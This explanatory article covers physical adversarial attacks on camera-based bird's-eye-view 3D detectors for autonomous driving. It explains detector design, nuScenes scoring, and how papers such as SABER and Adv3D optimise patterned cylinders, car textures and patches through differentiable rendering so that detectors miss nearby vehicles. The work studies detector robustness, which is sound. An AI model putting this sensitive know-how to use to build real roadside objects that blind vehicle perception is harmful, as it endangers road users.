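# Physical adversarial objects against bird's-eye-view 3D detectors in autonomous driving

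## What is a bird's-eye-view detector, and what is an adversarial object?

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector is a neural network that combines images from several cameras on a car into one map of the surroundings as seen from above, then uses that map to predict where other road users are. It outputs a list of three-dimensional boxes, each with a centre, length, width, height, heading and category, such as car or pedestrian. The planning software uses these boxes to decide how to drive. Carmakers like the camera-only versions because cameras are cheap compared with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances directly.

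An adversarial object is a 3D object with a colour or shape optimised to make a detector fail. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) inserted a patterned cylinder, two metres tall, next to the vehicles in recorded driving scenes, without changing the vehicles themselves. Three well-known BEV detectors then missed many of those vehicles or put them in the wrong place. A plain grey cylinder in the same spots had a much smaller effect.

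### From six cameras to one map

The usual camera layout in this research comes from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public driving dataset recorded with two Renault Zoe cars, each carrying six cameras. Five cameras face the front and sides. Each covers 70 degrees, and their centres are 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring images overlap by about 15 degrees. A wider rear camera covers 110 degrees, which completes the 360-degree view and overlaps the side cameras by about 20 degrees each. A vehicle in any of these overlaps appears in two images at once, seen from slightly different positions.

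To combine the images, the software needs two sets of numbers for every camera. The extrinsics give the camera's position on the car and the direction in which it points. The intrinsics describe the camera itself, mainly its focal length and the centre of its image. With both, any point around the car maps to a definite pixel: the extrinsics convert the point into the camera's own coordinates, and the intrinsics then scale its sideways and vertical offsets by the focal length and divide them by the distance. For an upright object facing the camera this gives the pinhole rule:

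size in pixels = focal length in pixels × size in metres / distance in metres

A camera whose 1,600-pixel-wide image spans 70 degrees has a focal length of roughly 1,140 pixels. An object two metres tall then appears about 228 pixels tall at 10 metres, 114 at 20 metres and 57 at 40.

A one-metre-tall object at 10 metres is also 114 pixels tall in the image, so the geometry of a single image can't distinguish it from the two-metre object at 20 metres. A pixel gives the direction from the camera but not the distance. A map seen from above needs both, and the two main families of BEV detector differ in how they handle the missing distance.

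### Two ways to fill the map

In both families, the map is a grid on the ground, centred on the ego vehicle (the car carrying the cameras). Each cell holds a list of numbers, called BEV features, that summarise what the images show at that place.

*BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) spreads the image content out into space according to estimated depth, a step taken from *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020).

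1. An image network turns each camera image into a coarser grid of feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes the local appearance.
2. For each position in that grid the network also predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of distances. In BEVDet these run from 1 to 60 metres, in steps of one metre when the map cells are 0.8 metres wide.
3. The detector places a copy of the feature vector at every one of these distances along the line of sight, scaled by the probability: c_d = α_d × c, where c is the vector and α_d the probability of distance d. The intrinsics and extrinsics give each copy its position in space. This is the "lift".
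4. It then ignores height and adds up all the copies that fall into the same cell of the map, whichever camera they came from. This is the "splat".
5. A second network processes the finished map, and a last part, the detection head, predicts the boxes.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a patch on the back of a van being 20 metres away and 0.2 to it being 21 metres away. The cell at 20 metres then receives four-fifths of the patch's features, and the cell behind it receives the rest. The features would all go to one cell if the network were certain of the depth, and would be spread evenly along the whole line of sight if it were wholly unsure. Philion and Fidler's method needs no distance sensor, even in training, because the network learns useful depths from the mapping task alone.

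*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this reliance on depth, since an error there carries over into the map and then into the boxes. It works from the map to the images instead. Its grid has 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, and every cell has its own learned vector, called a query. For each cell, the detector sets up a vertical column of four points at different heights and uses the known calibration to project them into the camera images. The points fall inside only some of the images. Around each projected point, the detector samples the image features at a few nearby positions, whose offsets and weights it computes from the query. It takes a weighted sum of these features, averages over the images that contain projected points, and writes the result into the cell. Six layers repeat this process, each refining the previous layer's map.

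BEVDet projects each image feature to the grid cells where it might belong, while BEVFormer starts from each cell and gathers the image features that might show it. BEVFormer does not estimate depth explicitly, but depth is still ambiguous in a single image. Cells along the same line of sight draw on overlapping parts of the image, and the model can learn which of them should contain the car only through training.

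Both designs use cells of half a metre or more, which is coarse compared with the gap between a car and a post next to it. The features of the car and the post therefore end up in the same cells or in adjacent ones, and later layers mix neighbouring cells further.

Many detectors also reuse earlier frames. *BEVDet4D* (Huang and Huang, 2022) keeps the previous frame's BEV features, shifts them to cancel the ego vehicle's motion, and joins them to the current ones. BEVFormer passes its BEV map from frame to frame and blends old and new features using learned weights. This BEV memory helps most with estimating speed, and it makes an attack more complicated to compute. Fusion models such as BEVFusion combine images with LiDAR points, which gives them measured distances and much higher accuracy.

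### nuScenes and its scores

nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Annotators marked the objects with 3D boxes in two frames per second, about 1.4 million boxes in all. The dataset is old by the standards of machine learning, but *OmniScene* (2025), a much later driving model, still treats it as a standard benchmark, and researchers who study attacks on BEV detectors use it too.

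Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found a real object. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. For example, if a predicted box is exactly the right size for a car 4.5 metres long but sits 0.9 metres too far forward, the boxes share 3.6 metres of length and cover 5.4 metres together, so the IoU is 0.67.

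For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues instead chose to match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A pedestrian takes up perhaps half a metre of ground, so a prediction that is 60 centimetres off can have an IoU of zero even though it is quite useful to a driver. Camera-only detectors often make errors of that size, so IoU would have given many of them a score of zero on small objects and made them impossible to rank.

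Mean average precision (mAP) is based on this rule. A detector gives every box a confidence score. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, excluding the parts where either is below 10 per cent. mAP is the mean of these values over the four distance limits and ten object classes.

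The nuScenes Detection Score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes that did match. It uses five average errors, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance), caps each at 1, and combines them with mAP:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10

BEVFormer's published results on the validation scenes give an mAP of 0.416 and five errors of 0.673, 0.274, 0.372, 0.394 and 0.198. The bracket is therefore 2.08 + 3.09, and NDS is 0.517. Half of the score depends on boxes that still match, so NDS can fall only modestly even when an attack makes the detector miss many vehicles. If an attack halved BEVFormer's mAP and left the five errors unchanged, NDS would drop by only a fifth, to about 0.41.

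Attack studies add a measure of their own, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of previously detected targets that the attack makes the detector lose. In *SABER*, Li and colleagues compute it as

ASR = 1 − (vehicles detected with the optimised object / vehicles detected with a plain object)

If a detector finds 100 vehicles with the grey cylinder in place and 60 with the patterned one, the ASR is 0.40. The plain object is a sensible baseline because any cylinder blocks part of the view, and vehicles missed for that reason are little evidence of the pattern's effect. The same study reports mAP and NDS under three conditions: the unmodified scene (Clean), the scene with the plain object (Init), and the scene with the optimised object (Adv).

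This ASR matches boxes to vehicles by IoU, at limits from 0.3 to 0.7, while the mAP in the same tables matches them by centre distance. The box that sat 0.9 metres too far forward counts as a missed vehicle at an IoU limit of 0.7 but as a detection at 0.5, and it passes three of the mAP's four distance limits. A high ASR at a strict limit can therefore mean that boxes have shifted by less than a metre. Other studies use other criteria, so two success rates are comparable only if their criteria match.

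### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. The usual method borrows the machinery of training. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of an error measure, the loss, with respect to the network's weights, that is, how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and shifts the input to make the loss larger. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

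x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most any pixel value may change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, ran both methods on seven 3D detectors. Ten steps of PGD, with each pixel value allowed to move by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, cut BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 6.3 per cent. No person would notice the change to the images. The drop is large, but the attacker has to write directly to every pixel of every camera image, which on a moving car would require having already broken into its computer.

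The maker of an adversarial object can change only its surface colours and shape, which reach the detector through the camera at distances and angles that vary with the traffic. The gradient has to pass from the detector's output back to the pixels, and then from the pixels to the object. The second step requires differentiable rendering, a way of drawing the object into the image that lets gradients pass through.

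Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the researcher optimises and tests the object on the same model, which shows how badly a detector can fail. In a transfer attack, the researcher optimises the object on one model and tests it on another. This is closer to the position of an outsider, who will rarely have the weights of a carmaker's detector.

A universal object is one fixed object that has to work across many scenes. For example, *SABER* optimises a single cylinder over 28,130 annotated frames and tests it on 6,019 others. Designing such an object is harder than tailoring a pattern to one photograph, but more relevant, because a roadside object can't be repainted for each passing car.

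An invasive attack alters the target itself, for instance with a printed patch on a car's rear. A non-invasive attack changes only the target's surroundings. *SABER* calls invasive attacks impractical, because the attacker needs physical access to the target and cannot alter every vehicle on the road. That objection is fair if the concern is attacks on strangers' vehicles. It is a weaker reason to leave invasive attacks out of a test programme, since a detector that misses a lorry because of what is printed on its side is flawed regardless of who printed it.

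Attacks also have different goals, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is to hide another vehicle, as the *SABER* cylinder does to the car beside it. Another is to hide the altered object itself. Zhu and colleagues digitally pasted a patch onto a fixed position on a car's bodywork, and a detector called BEVDepth missed the car in three frames. Success at hiding the altered object is weak evidence that an object can hide a vehicle beside it. A patch replaces part of the car's image, which the detector uses to recognise the car, whereas an object beside the car leaves most of the car's pixels unchanged, so the failure must come from how the detector combines the car with its surroundings.

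An attacker may also want to make the detector report a vehicle that is not there. Jian Wang and colleagues, whose work the *SABER* paper cites, optimised a poster that lies on the ground and triggers false detections. These could make the car brake or swerve for no reason. False detections reduce mAP because they lower precision, but they do not affect an ASR that counts lost vehicles.

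## Why must the object look right in every camera and every frame?

Fooling a detector with one edited photograph is weak evidence that a real object would fool it on a moving car. The car photographs a roadside object many times as it drives past, sometimes with two cameras at once, and a BEV detector combines several of those photographs before it predicts a box. If only one is edited, the others may show the target well enough for the detector to find it. If a researcher edits each one separately, there may be no real object that could produce all of them.

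### One object, several images

Suppose an object two metres tall stands 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and the front camera has a focal length of 1,266 pixels. By the pinhole rule, the object is 1,266 × 2 / 20 ≈ 127 pixels tall in the image. The car then drives five metres, which takes half a second at 36 km/h. The object is now 15 metres away and 1,266 × 2 / 15 ≈ 169 pixels tall. It has grown by a third, and it would grow by the same proportion at any focal length.

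Now suppose the researcher pastes the same 127-pixel picture into both images. At 15 metres, 127 pixels correspond to a height of 1.5 metres. The two images then show either an object that has shrunk by half a metre or one that has moved five metres forward along with the car. No fixed object looks like this, so fooling a detector with the pair doesn't show that a roadside post could fool it.

The mismatch matters most for a detector with a BEV memory. When the car moves forward five metres, BEVDet4D shifts its previous map to match, so the old and new features of a real post lie in the same cells, 15 metres ahead. If the detector judges distance by size, the pasted picture appears 20 metres ahead in both frames. After the shift, its old features lie at 15 metres and its new ones at 20, much as they would for a vehicle driving ahead at 36 km/h. This apparent motion could confuse the detector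 in a way that no stationary object can, which would make the attack look too strong. It could also spoil the pattern's effect and make the attack look too weak.

Neighbouring cameras create the same problem at a single moment. Two cameras a metre apart see an object in directions that differ by up to about 6 degrees if it is 10 metres away, and up to about 3 degrees if it is 20 metres away. The object's distance can be worked out from that difference, but not from a single image alone. The cameras also see the surface at different angles, so a flat panel that squarely faces one camera looks narrower to the other. If a researcher makes a separate patch for each image, the two patches may not match in distance, angle or even pattern.

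In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every object in every camera image of every frame, and pasted it over the middle of the object. With patches covering 5 per cent of each object's box in the image, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 0.370 to 0.049. A car in the overlap between two cameras had two different patterns at once, and both changed with every frame, so no printed patch could reproduce the attack. The result is still useful as a worst case for the network.

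### Patches fixed to the car in three dimensions

The same study proposed a remedy, which Zhu and colleagues call the 3D consistent patch attack, and it appears to be the first test of BEV detectors to require agreement across both cameras and frames. The patch has a fixed size in metres and a fixed place on the target's 3D box, which gives the position of its four corners in space. The camera calibration converts those corners into pixels in each image, where they form a four-sided shape. For each pixel (x, y) inside that shape, the program looks up the matching point (u, v) on the flat patch:

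u = (a·x + b·y + c) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

v = (d·x + e·y + f) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

The eight coefficients a to h describe how perspective distorts a flat surface. Four corners with two coordinates each give eight equations, exactly enough to solve for the coefficients. Every step is differentiable, so gradients from all the images flow back to a single patch.

The first of two case studies used only objects in the regions where camera views overlap. The patches faced the ego vehicle, and both cameras saw the same patch in correct perspective, but the researchers still optimised new patches for each frame. With 5 per cent patches, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 0.290 to 0.041, and BEVDet's from 0.194 to 0.033. BEVFormer kept about 14 per cent of its score, compared with 13 per cent when every image had its own patch. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different objects, but it suggests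 that using the same patch for both cameras weakens the attack very little.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from this case that BEV models do worse under attack than models without a BEV map. The results for camera-only detectors support a narrower conclusion, because combining the cameras seems to matter more here than having a map. FCOS3D, which processes each image separately, kept 61 per cent of its mAP. DETR3D, which combines the cameras without building a map, fell from 0.273 to 0.035, slightly lower than BEVFormer.

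In the second case study, each object in a scene kept the same patches in every frame, and the optimisation maximised the detector's average error over the whole sequence. The table compares the resulting mAP with results from two tests of flat patches that ignore 3D geometry. In one test, every image had its own patches, and in the other, all objects of a category, such as all cars, shared one patch across the whole dataset. All patches are the 5 per cent size.

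| Detector | Clean | New flat patch per image | One flat patch per category | Fixed 3D patches per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.292 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| BEVDepth | 0.332 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.060 | 0.155 | 0.163 |
| FCOS3D | 0.298 | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| BEVFusion (with LiDAR) | 0.685 | 0.391 | 0.643 | 0.549 |

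Requiring temporal consistency barely helps BEVDet, whose mAP is close to zero with or without it. BEVFormer keeps about half of its score when the same pattern has to last for a whole scene. The last two columns are close for most of the camera-only detectors, although only the last one involves correct perspective. This suggests that the attack weakens mainly because one pattern has to work in many images, and much less because the pattern has to be geometrically correct. The patches also differ in number, placement and optimisation, so the comparison is only a hint.

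Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's resistance to its BEV memory. In their test of the scene-long attack, BEVFormer's NDS was 0.350 with memory and 0.303 without it. BEVDet's NDS under the same attack was 0.127, so memory explains only about a fifth of the gap between the two detectors.

These patches are still very different from a roadside object. The attack is invasive because it places them on the targets themselves, and it does so for every object in the scene. The researchers also optimised the patches on the test frames, so the results provide little evidence of how one pattern would perform on a different street.

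### Random poses are a separate requirement

Making a pattern survive changes of viewpoint is an older problem than BEV detection. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The optimiser draws random conditions again and again, and improves the object's average performance over all of them. For a coloured object in a driving scene, the problem is to find the colours z that minimise

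E over x and b of L(f(I(x, b, z)))

Here x is a random background image, b is a random pose (the object's position and heading), I(x, b, z) is the image with the object drawn into it, f is the detector, and L is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. A computer can't average over every possible pose, so it averages over a small random batch at each step.

EOT draws each pose independently, so one draw might put the object 12 metres ahead and the next might put it 15 metres ahead and turn it sideways. Spatial and temporal consistency apply within a single evaluation of the loss, where all the images that go into one prediction must show the object in one place. Zhu and colleagues consider EOT insufficient for driving because it does not enforce this consistency.

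An attack can meet either requirement without the other. The scene-long patches are consistent, but only for the viewpoints in one scene. An object trained on random poses may work from many distances, but the test may use combinations of views that can't occur together. Meeting both requirements is fairly easy, though. A program can pick a random place in the world, render the object there in every camera and frame the detector uses, and average the loss over many places.

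If a detector uses one image at a time and has no memory, each prediction depends on a single pose of the object. An object that works from every pose along a drive therefore works for the whole drive, with no separate requirement for consistency between images. Consistency within a scene matters when camera views overlap or the detector reuses earlier frames, so its importance depends on the detector under test.

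### A whole vehicle with an adversarial surface

Li, Lian and Chen (2023) used EOT in *Adv3D* to build a non-invasive attack, a car whose paintwork makes a detector miss the objects around it. They represented the car as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small neural network that gives a colour and a density for any point in space. A renderer uses these values to compute the camera's view. Images rendered from a NeRF tend to look more like photographs than those rendered from a mesh of coloured triangles.

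They started from a realistic computer-generated car and changed only its texture, because an unusual shape would be hard to build. At each step, the program rendered the car at a random position and heading on the ground in front of the camera and pasted it over a training image. It then adjusted the texture to lower the detector's confidence in every predicted box, including the one around the pasted car. This loss needs no annotations because it lowers confidence in all predictions, whether or not they are correct. The researchers optimised the texture on the 700 nuScenes training scenes and tested it on the 150 validation scenes, again with random poses.

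| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP with adversarial car | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.2980 | 0.1272 | 57% |
| PGD-Det | 0.3174 | 0.1321 | 58% |
| DETR3D | 0.3470 | 0.1336 | 61% |
| BEVDet | 0.3076 | 0.1325 | 57% |
| BEVFormer-Tiny | 0.2524 | 0.1217 | 52% |
| BEVFormer-Base | 0.4167 | 0.2376 | 43% |

PGD-Det is a detector and is unrelated to the PGD attack. The last three detectors build a BEV map and the first three don't, yet the BEV detectors lost no more performance than the others. This result fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' view that BEV maps make a detector more vulnerable. BEVFormer-Base held up best, and Li, Lian and Chen attribute its lead over the Tiny version to a stronger image network.

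Painting only part of the car was almost as effective as painting all of it. With a pattern on just the front, side or rear, BEVDet's mAP was between 0.148 and 0.151, against 0.132 for the full pattern. Cars optimised on other detectors also did nearly as well, reducing BEVDet's mAP to between 0.140 and 0.148. The patterns may transfer well between detectors, but similar scores would also be expected if adding any car to the picture caused much of the damage.

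### How much of the drop is ordinary occlusion?

*SABER* argues that *Adv3D* gets perspective and occlusion wrong because it renders a car from a specific viewpoint and pastes it onto the image without regard to the scene's geometry.

On occlusion, the objection is plainly right. *Adv3D* composes the attacked image as

image = car × M + scene × (1 − M)

where the mask M is 1 at pixels that show the car and 0 elsewhere. The formula contains no distances, so the pasted car always covers whatever was in the photograph. A pasted car 15 metres away can hide a real one 8 metres away.

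A car can also hide much of the scene behind it. With a focal length of 1,266 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long standing sideways at 10 metres is about 570 pixels wide, more than a third of a 1,600-pixel image. Li, Lian and Chen varied the car's pose and found that the attack worked best when the car was close to the camera or side-on to it. They suggested that the attack's strength depends on how much of the image the car fills. A larger car in the image shows the detector more of the pattern but also covers more of the scene, so either effect could explain the finding.

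The same paper includes a control that helps to separate them. A pasted car with its normal texture lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.307 to 0.234, and the adversarial texture lowered it further, to 0.132. The plain car therefore accounts for 0.073 of the total drop of 0.175, or about 42 per cent. Li, Lian and Chen acknowledge that occlusion is part of the cause. They also point out that they did not add the pasted car to the list of correct answers, so a detector that finds it is marked down for a false detection. The adversarial texture often hides the pasted car too, which removes some of those errors and raises the score. The remaining 0.102 therefore understates, if anything, the texture's effect on the real objects.

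The first version of the *SABER* paper, *The Meeseeks Mesh* (2025), repeated the *Adv3D* attack on BEVDet. The plain cars did much more damage this time, lowering mAP from 0.3086 on clean scenes to 0.1727. The adversarial cars lowered it to 0.0967.

| BEVDet test | Clean mAP | Plain object | Adversarial object | Drop due to plain object | Further drop due to pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adv3D*, own control | 0.307 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 24% | 44% |
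| *Adv3D*, repeated in *The Meeseeks Mesh* | 0.3086 | 0.1727 | 0.0967 | 44% | 44% |
| *SABER* cylinder, without occlusion handling | 0.3086 | 0.2625 | 0.1298 | 15% | 51% |

The last column gives the drop as a share of the mAP that was left with the plain object in place. A plain car lowered mAP by different amounts in the two *Adv3D* tests, perhaps because the cars covered different amounts of the scene, but the pattern removed 44 per cent of the remaining mAP in both. The 57 per cent drop in *Adv3D*'s main results therefore overstates the pattern's effect, though most of the effect remains after correcting for the plain car. The cylinder's pattern has a similar effect, and the cylinder blocks far less of the view. It therefore isolates the effect of the pattern better, although it also causes some occlusion.

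*The Meeseeks Mesh* also reports that the *Adv3D* car degrades detection across the whole scene, while the cylinder mostly affects vehicles. Average precision for barriers was 0.230 with the car and 0.451 with the cylinder. This is weaker evidence of a flaw, because *Adv3D* was meant to degrade detection across the whole scene, and its loss lowers the confidence of every box.

The complaint about perspective carries less weight against these results. *Adv3D* renders its car at a specific position, so the car does look larger as it gets closer. The car can look inconsistent between cameras only where their views overlap. Li, Lian and Chen varied its position within an area 10 to 15 metres ahead and up to 5 metres to either side, and the overlaps cover only about a tenth of that area if one ignores the small distances between the cameras. BEVDet doesn't use earlier frames, so the car's jump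 to a new random place in the next frame can't affect it. The jump could affect BEVFormer, which does use earlier frames, so *Adv3D*'s BEVFormer results are harder to interpret.

Comparing with a plain object also leaves part of the problem unsolved. A detector may barely find a vehicle that is half hidden behind a pasted car, and making it miss that vehicle takes a much weaker pattern than if the vehicle were in full view. The comparison counts all such misses as effects of the pattern, even when the pasted car hides parts of the vehicle that a real car in the same position would have left visible.

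## How is a 3D object drawn into the camera images so that it can be optimised?

A differentiable renderer draws the adversarial object into every camera image of a recorded scene and computes how each pixel would change if the object's colours or shape changed slightly. These derivatives carry the gradient from the pixels back to the object. The *SABER* cylinder illustrates this process well because Li and colleagues optimised both its colours and its shape.

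### From the object to the photographs

The cylinder is a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles called faces. It has 3,240 faces, which meet at 1,642 points called vertices. A texture map, a flat image wrapped around the surface, gives the faces their colours. The plain version is grey, with a radius of 0.3 metres and a height of 2 metres. The optimiser can change the texture and move the vertices, but it can't change which vertices each face joins.

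The program places the cylinder beside a vehicle by using the vehicle's annotated 3D box. Suppose x points forward, y points left and z points up, and the box has centre (x, y, z), length l, width w, height h and heading θ. Its bottom corner at the right rear is then at

(x − (l/2)·cos θ + (w/2)·sin θ, y − (l/2)·sin θ − (w/2)·cos θ, z − h/2)

The *SABER* paper prints the two width terms with the opposite signs, which is correct if y points right. From this corner c, the program moves away from the side of the vehicle to find the object's position p:

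p = c + (r + d)·n

Here n is a unit vector, r is the distance from the object's centre to its surface in that direction, and d is the gap, which is 0.1 metres in the main tests. For example, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide might be centred 20 metres straight ahead, facing the same way as the ego vehicle. Its rear right corner is then 17.75 metres ahead and 0.95 metres to the right, so the cylinder's axis is 1.35 metres to the right.

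The next step converts each vertex v into the coordinates of each camera:

v_cam = R·v + T

R is a rotation and T is a shift, and both come from the camera's extrinsics. The intrinsics then give the pixel:

column = f·X/Z + c_x

row = f·Y/Z + c_y

X, Y and Z are the vertex's distances to the right of, below and in front of the camera. The focal length f is in pixels, and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image.

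Suppose the front camera has a focal length of 1,266 pixels and is 1.5 metres above the road, at the point from which the example measures distances. The cylinder's axis then appears 1,266 × 1.35 / 17.75 ≈ 96 pixels to the right of the image centre. Its foot is 107 pixels below the centre and its top is 36 pixels above. The program repeats this calculation for every camera, using the same vertices but a different R and T, so all the cameras show the cylinder at the same place in the world.

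The renderer then fills in the projected triangles, a step called rasterisation. *SABER* uses PyTorch3D, an open-source library from Facebook AI Research. For each camera it produces a colour image of the object and a soft mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and describes how strongly the object covers it. The program combines them with the photograph by alpha blending, the same formula that *Adv3D* uses to paste in its car:

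I = c × m + b × (1 − m)

At each pixel, c is now the object's colour, b is the photograph's colour and m is the mask. A pixel on the cylinder's outline with a mask value of 0.3 becomes 30 per cent cylinder and 70 per cent street. If there are several cylinders, the program draws the farthest first so nearer ones cover those behind them. Before blending, another step removes the parts of the mask where a real object stands in front.

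The blending changes only the pixels that the object covers. The result has the right perspective but doesn't fully simulate light, since it lacks the object's shadow on the road and its reflection in the car's paintwork. The plain cylinder has no shadow either, so the missing shadow alone can't explain why the patterned one harms detection more.

### How much of the pattern reaches the detector

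Detectors usually shrink the photographs before processing them. In these tests, BEVDet's input is 704 pixels wide and the original photograph is 1,600, so every length in the image is multiplied by 0.44. Larger inputs improve accuracy only a little and require much more computation. When Huang and colleagues raised the input of one BEVDet version from 704 × 256 to 1,056 × 384 pixels, its mAP rose from 0.298 to 0.318, but each prediction took 70 per cent more arithmetic.

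The table gives the cylinder's height and width in pixels, again for a focal length of 1,266 pixels in the original photograph. BEVFormer's input is 1,280 pixels wide.

| Distance | Original photograph | BEVDet input | BEVFormer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 253 × 76 | 111 × 33 | 203 × 61 |
| 40 m | 63 × 19 | 28 × 8 | 51 × 15 |

At 10 metres the cylinder fills about 2 per cent of one BEVDet image, and at 40 metres about 0.13 per cent. One pixel covers 1.8 centimetres of the cylinder's surface at 10 metres and 7.2 centimetres at 40. A striped pattern needs at least one pixel for each stripe, so at 40 metres stripes narrower than about 7 centimetres blur together. Fine texture can therefore help the attack only when the object is close, and a pattern that works at all distances needs large patches of colour.

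Li and colleagues' results with a texture optimised for printing are consistent with this. The loss penalised differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered object, which discourages fine detail. In simulation, BEVDet's mAP was 0.137 with this texture and 0.136 with one optimised without the penalty. Li and colleagues also varied the brightness when optimising the printable texture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but losing some fine detail did little harm to the attack.

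A pattern can also depend too much on its apparent size during training. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) recoloured a traffic cone to stop detectors from recognising it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the colours with the cone always 6.5 metres ahead in the current frame. BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone was 0.07 at that distance, 0.28 at 8 metres and 0.60 at 10 metres. The cone fine-tuned for another detector, DeepInteraction, still worked at 10 metres, with a confidence below 0.01, so the problem does not affect every detector equally.

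### From the loss back to the object

The detector predicts boxes from the finished images, and the program computes the attacker's loss from its output. In *SABER* the loss falls when, for instance, the detector becomes less confident about the target vehicle or puts its box in the wrong place. The chain rule then gives the effect of any colour in the texture on the loss. For one colour value t in the texture map, ignoring lighting, it is

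∂L/∂t = sum over all cameras and pixels of (∂L/∂I × m × k)

The first factor is the effect of a pixel's value I on the loss. Computing it requires the detector's weights, so this kind of optimisation needs white-box access. The second factor is the mask, which reduces the object's influence on partly covered pixels during blending. The third, k, is the share of t in the object's colour at that pixel.

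Suppose one spot on the cylinder appears in two overlapping camera images, covering a single pixel in each, with m = 1 and k = 1. Let ∂L/∂I be −0.004 in the first image and +0.001 in the second. The sum is −0.003, so the optimiser makes the spot brighter, which lowers the total loss but slightly weakens the attack in the second image. Because both images share one texture, the spot cannot have the best colour for each, as two separate patches could. The gradient is summed in the same way over all the frames in a training batch and all the copies of the cylinder in a scene.

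The gradient for the shape comes mainly through the mask. Differentiating the blending formula gives

∂I/∂m = c − b

so the effect of moving the outline depends on the contrast between the object and the street behind it. If they have the same colour, moving the outline changes nothing in the image, and the gradient is zero. Otherwise, the gradient continues back through the projection and the camera transform to the vertices. A vertex that moves one centimetre sideways at 10 metres shifts by about 1.3 pixels in the original photograph, and at 40 metres by about 0.3.

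The optimiser makes a small change to the texture and vertices that should lower the loss, and the program renders the object again. On eight GPUs, the full optimisation took about 14 hours against BEVDet and 57 against BEVFormer.

### The problem with edges

An ordinary renderer would block the gradient to the object's shape. For each pixel, it finds the triangles that cover the pixel's centre and copies the colour of the nearest one. Suppose a pixel's centre is 0.3 pixels outside the cylinder's outline. If the outline moves outwards by 0.1 pixels, the pixel still shows the street, so the gradient is zero, even though moving the outline further would change the pixel's colour. When the outline passes the pixel's centre, the colour jumps to the cylinder's, and the gradient does not exist at that point.

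A pixel's colour also changes in a single step when one triangle moves in front of another. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) smooths out both kinds of jump with a method from *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019).

The method gives each triangle a weight at each pixel that depends on the distance between the pixel and the triangle's nearest edge. With d now standing for that distance, the weight is

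D = sigmoid(±d²/σ)

with a plus sign if the pixel is inside the triangle and a minus sign if it is outside. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ controls the amount of blur. On the edge itself, D is 0.5. When d² equals σ, it is 0.73 inside the triangle and 0.27 outside, and at twice that distance it is 0.98 and 0.02. A pixel just outside the outline now changes slightly whenever the outline moves, which gives the optimiser a direction.

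To combine the triangles into a mask, Liu and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities and compute the chance that at least one triangle covers the pixel:

m = 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)(1 − D₃)…

The colour is a weighted average of the triangles' colours that strongly favours nearer triangles. A second setting, γ, controls how strongly it favours them. As σ and γ approach zero, the result approaches an ordinary rendered image.

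The renderer has to blur the image to get this gradient. If σ is very small, the image is sharp, but only pixels right next to an edge provide a useful gradient for the shape. A larger σ extends the gradient to pixels farther from the edge, but the detector then gets a softer image than a real camera would record. Some other renderers avoid this trade-off. For example, Nvdiffrast keeps the normal appearance of the image, according to *Dressi* (2022), a paper on another differentiable renderer.

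Soft rasterisation also needs a lot of memory, because several triangles can contribute to each pixel. PyTorch3D keeps only the nearest few, and according to its documentation, it uses 48 bytes for each triangle at each pixel. At ten triangles per pixel, an image takes about 87 megabytes at BEVDet's input size and 452 megabytes at BEVFormer's. The detector's own calculations have to fit in the same memory.

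Citing memory limits, Li and colleagues trained with only four cylinders per image against BEVDet and two against BEVFormer, but they tested with 15. Their main results therefore come from scenes where many vehicles have a cylinder beside them, a much heavier attack than one object at the roadside.

### Colour matters more than shape

Soft rasterisation is needed mainly for optimising the object's shape. When the shape and position are fixed, a pixel's colour already changes smoothly with the texture in an ordinary renderer. Li and colleagues optimised the cylinder's shape and colour separately against BEVDet to test how much each contributes. This test did not handle occlusion by other objects.

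| What the optimiser could change | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain cylinder) | 0.3579 | 0.2625 |
| Shape only | 0.3505 | 0.2519 |
| Colour only | 0.2136 | 0.1357 |
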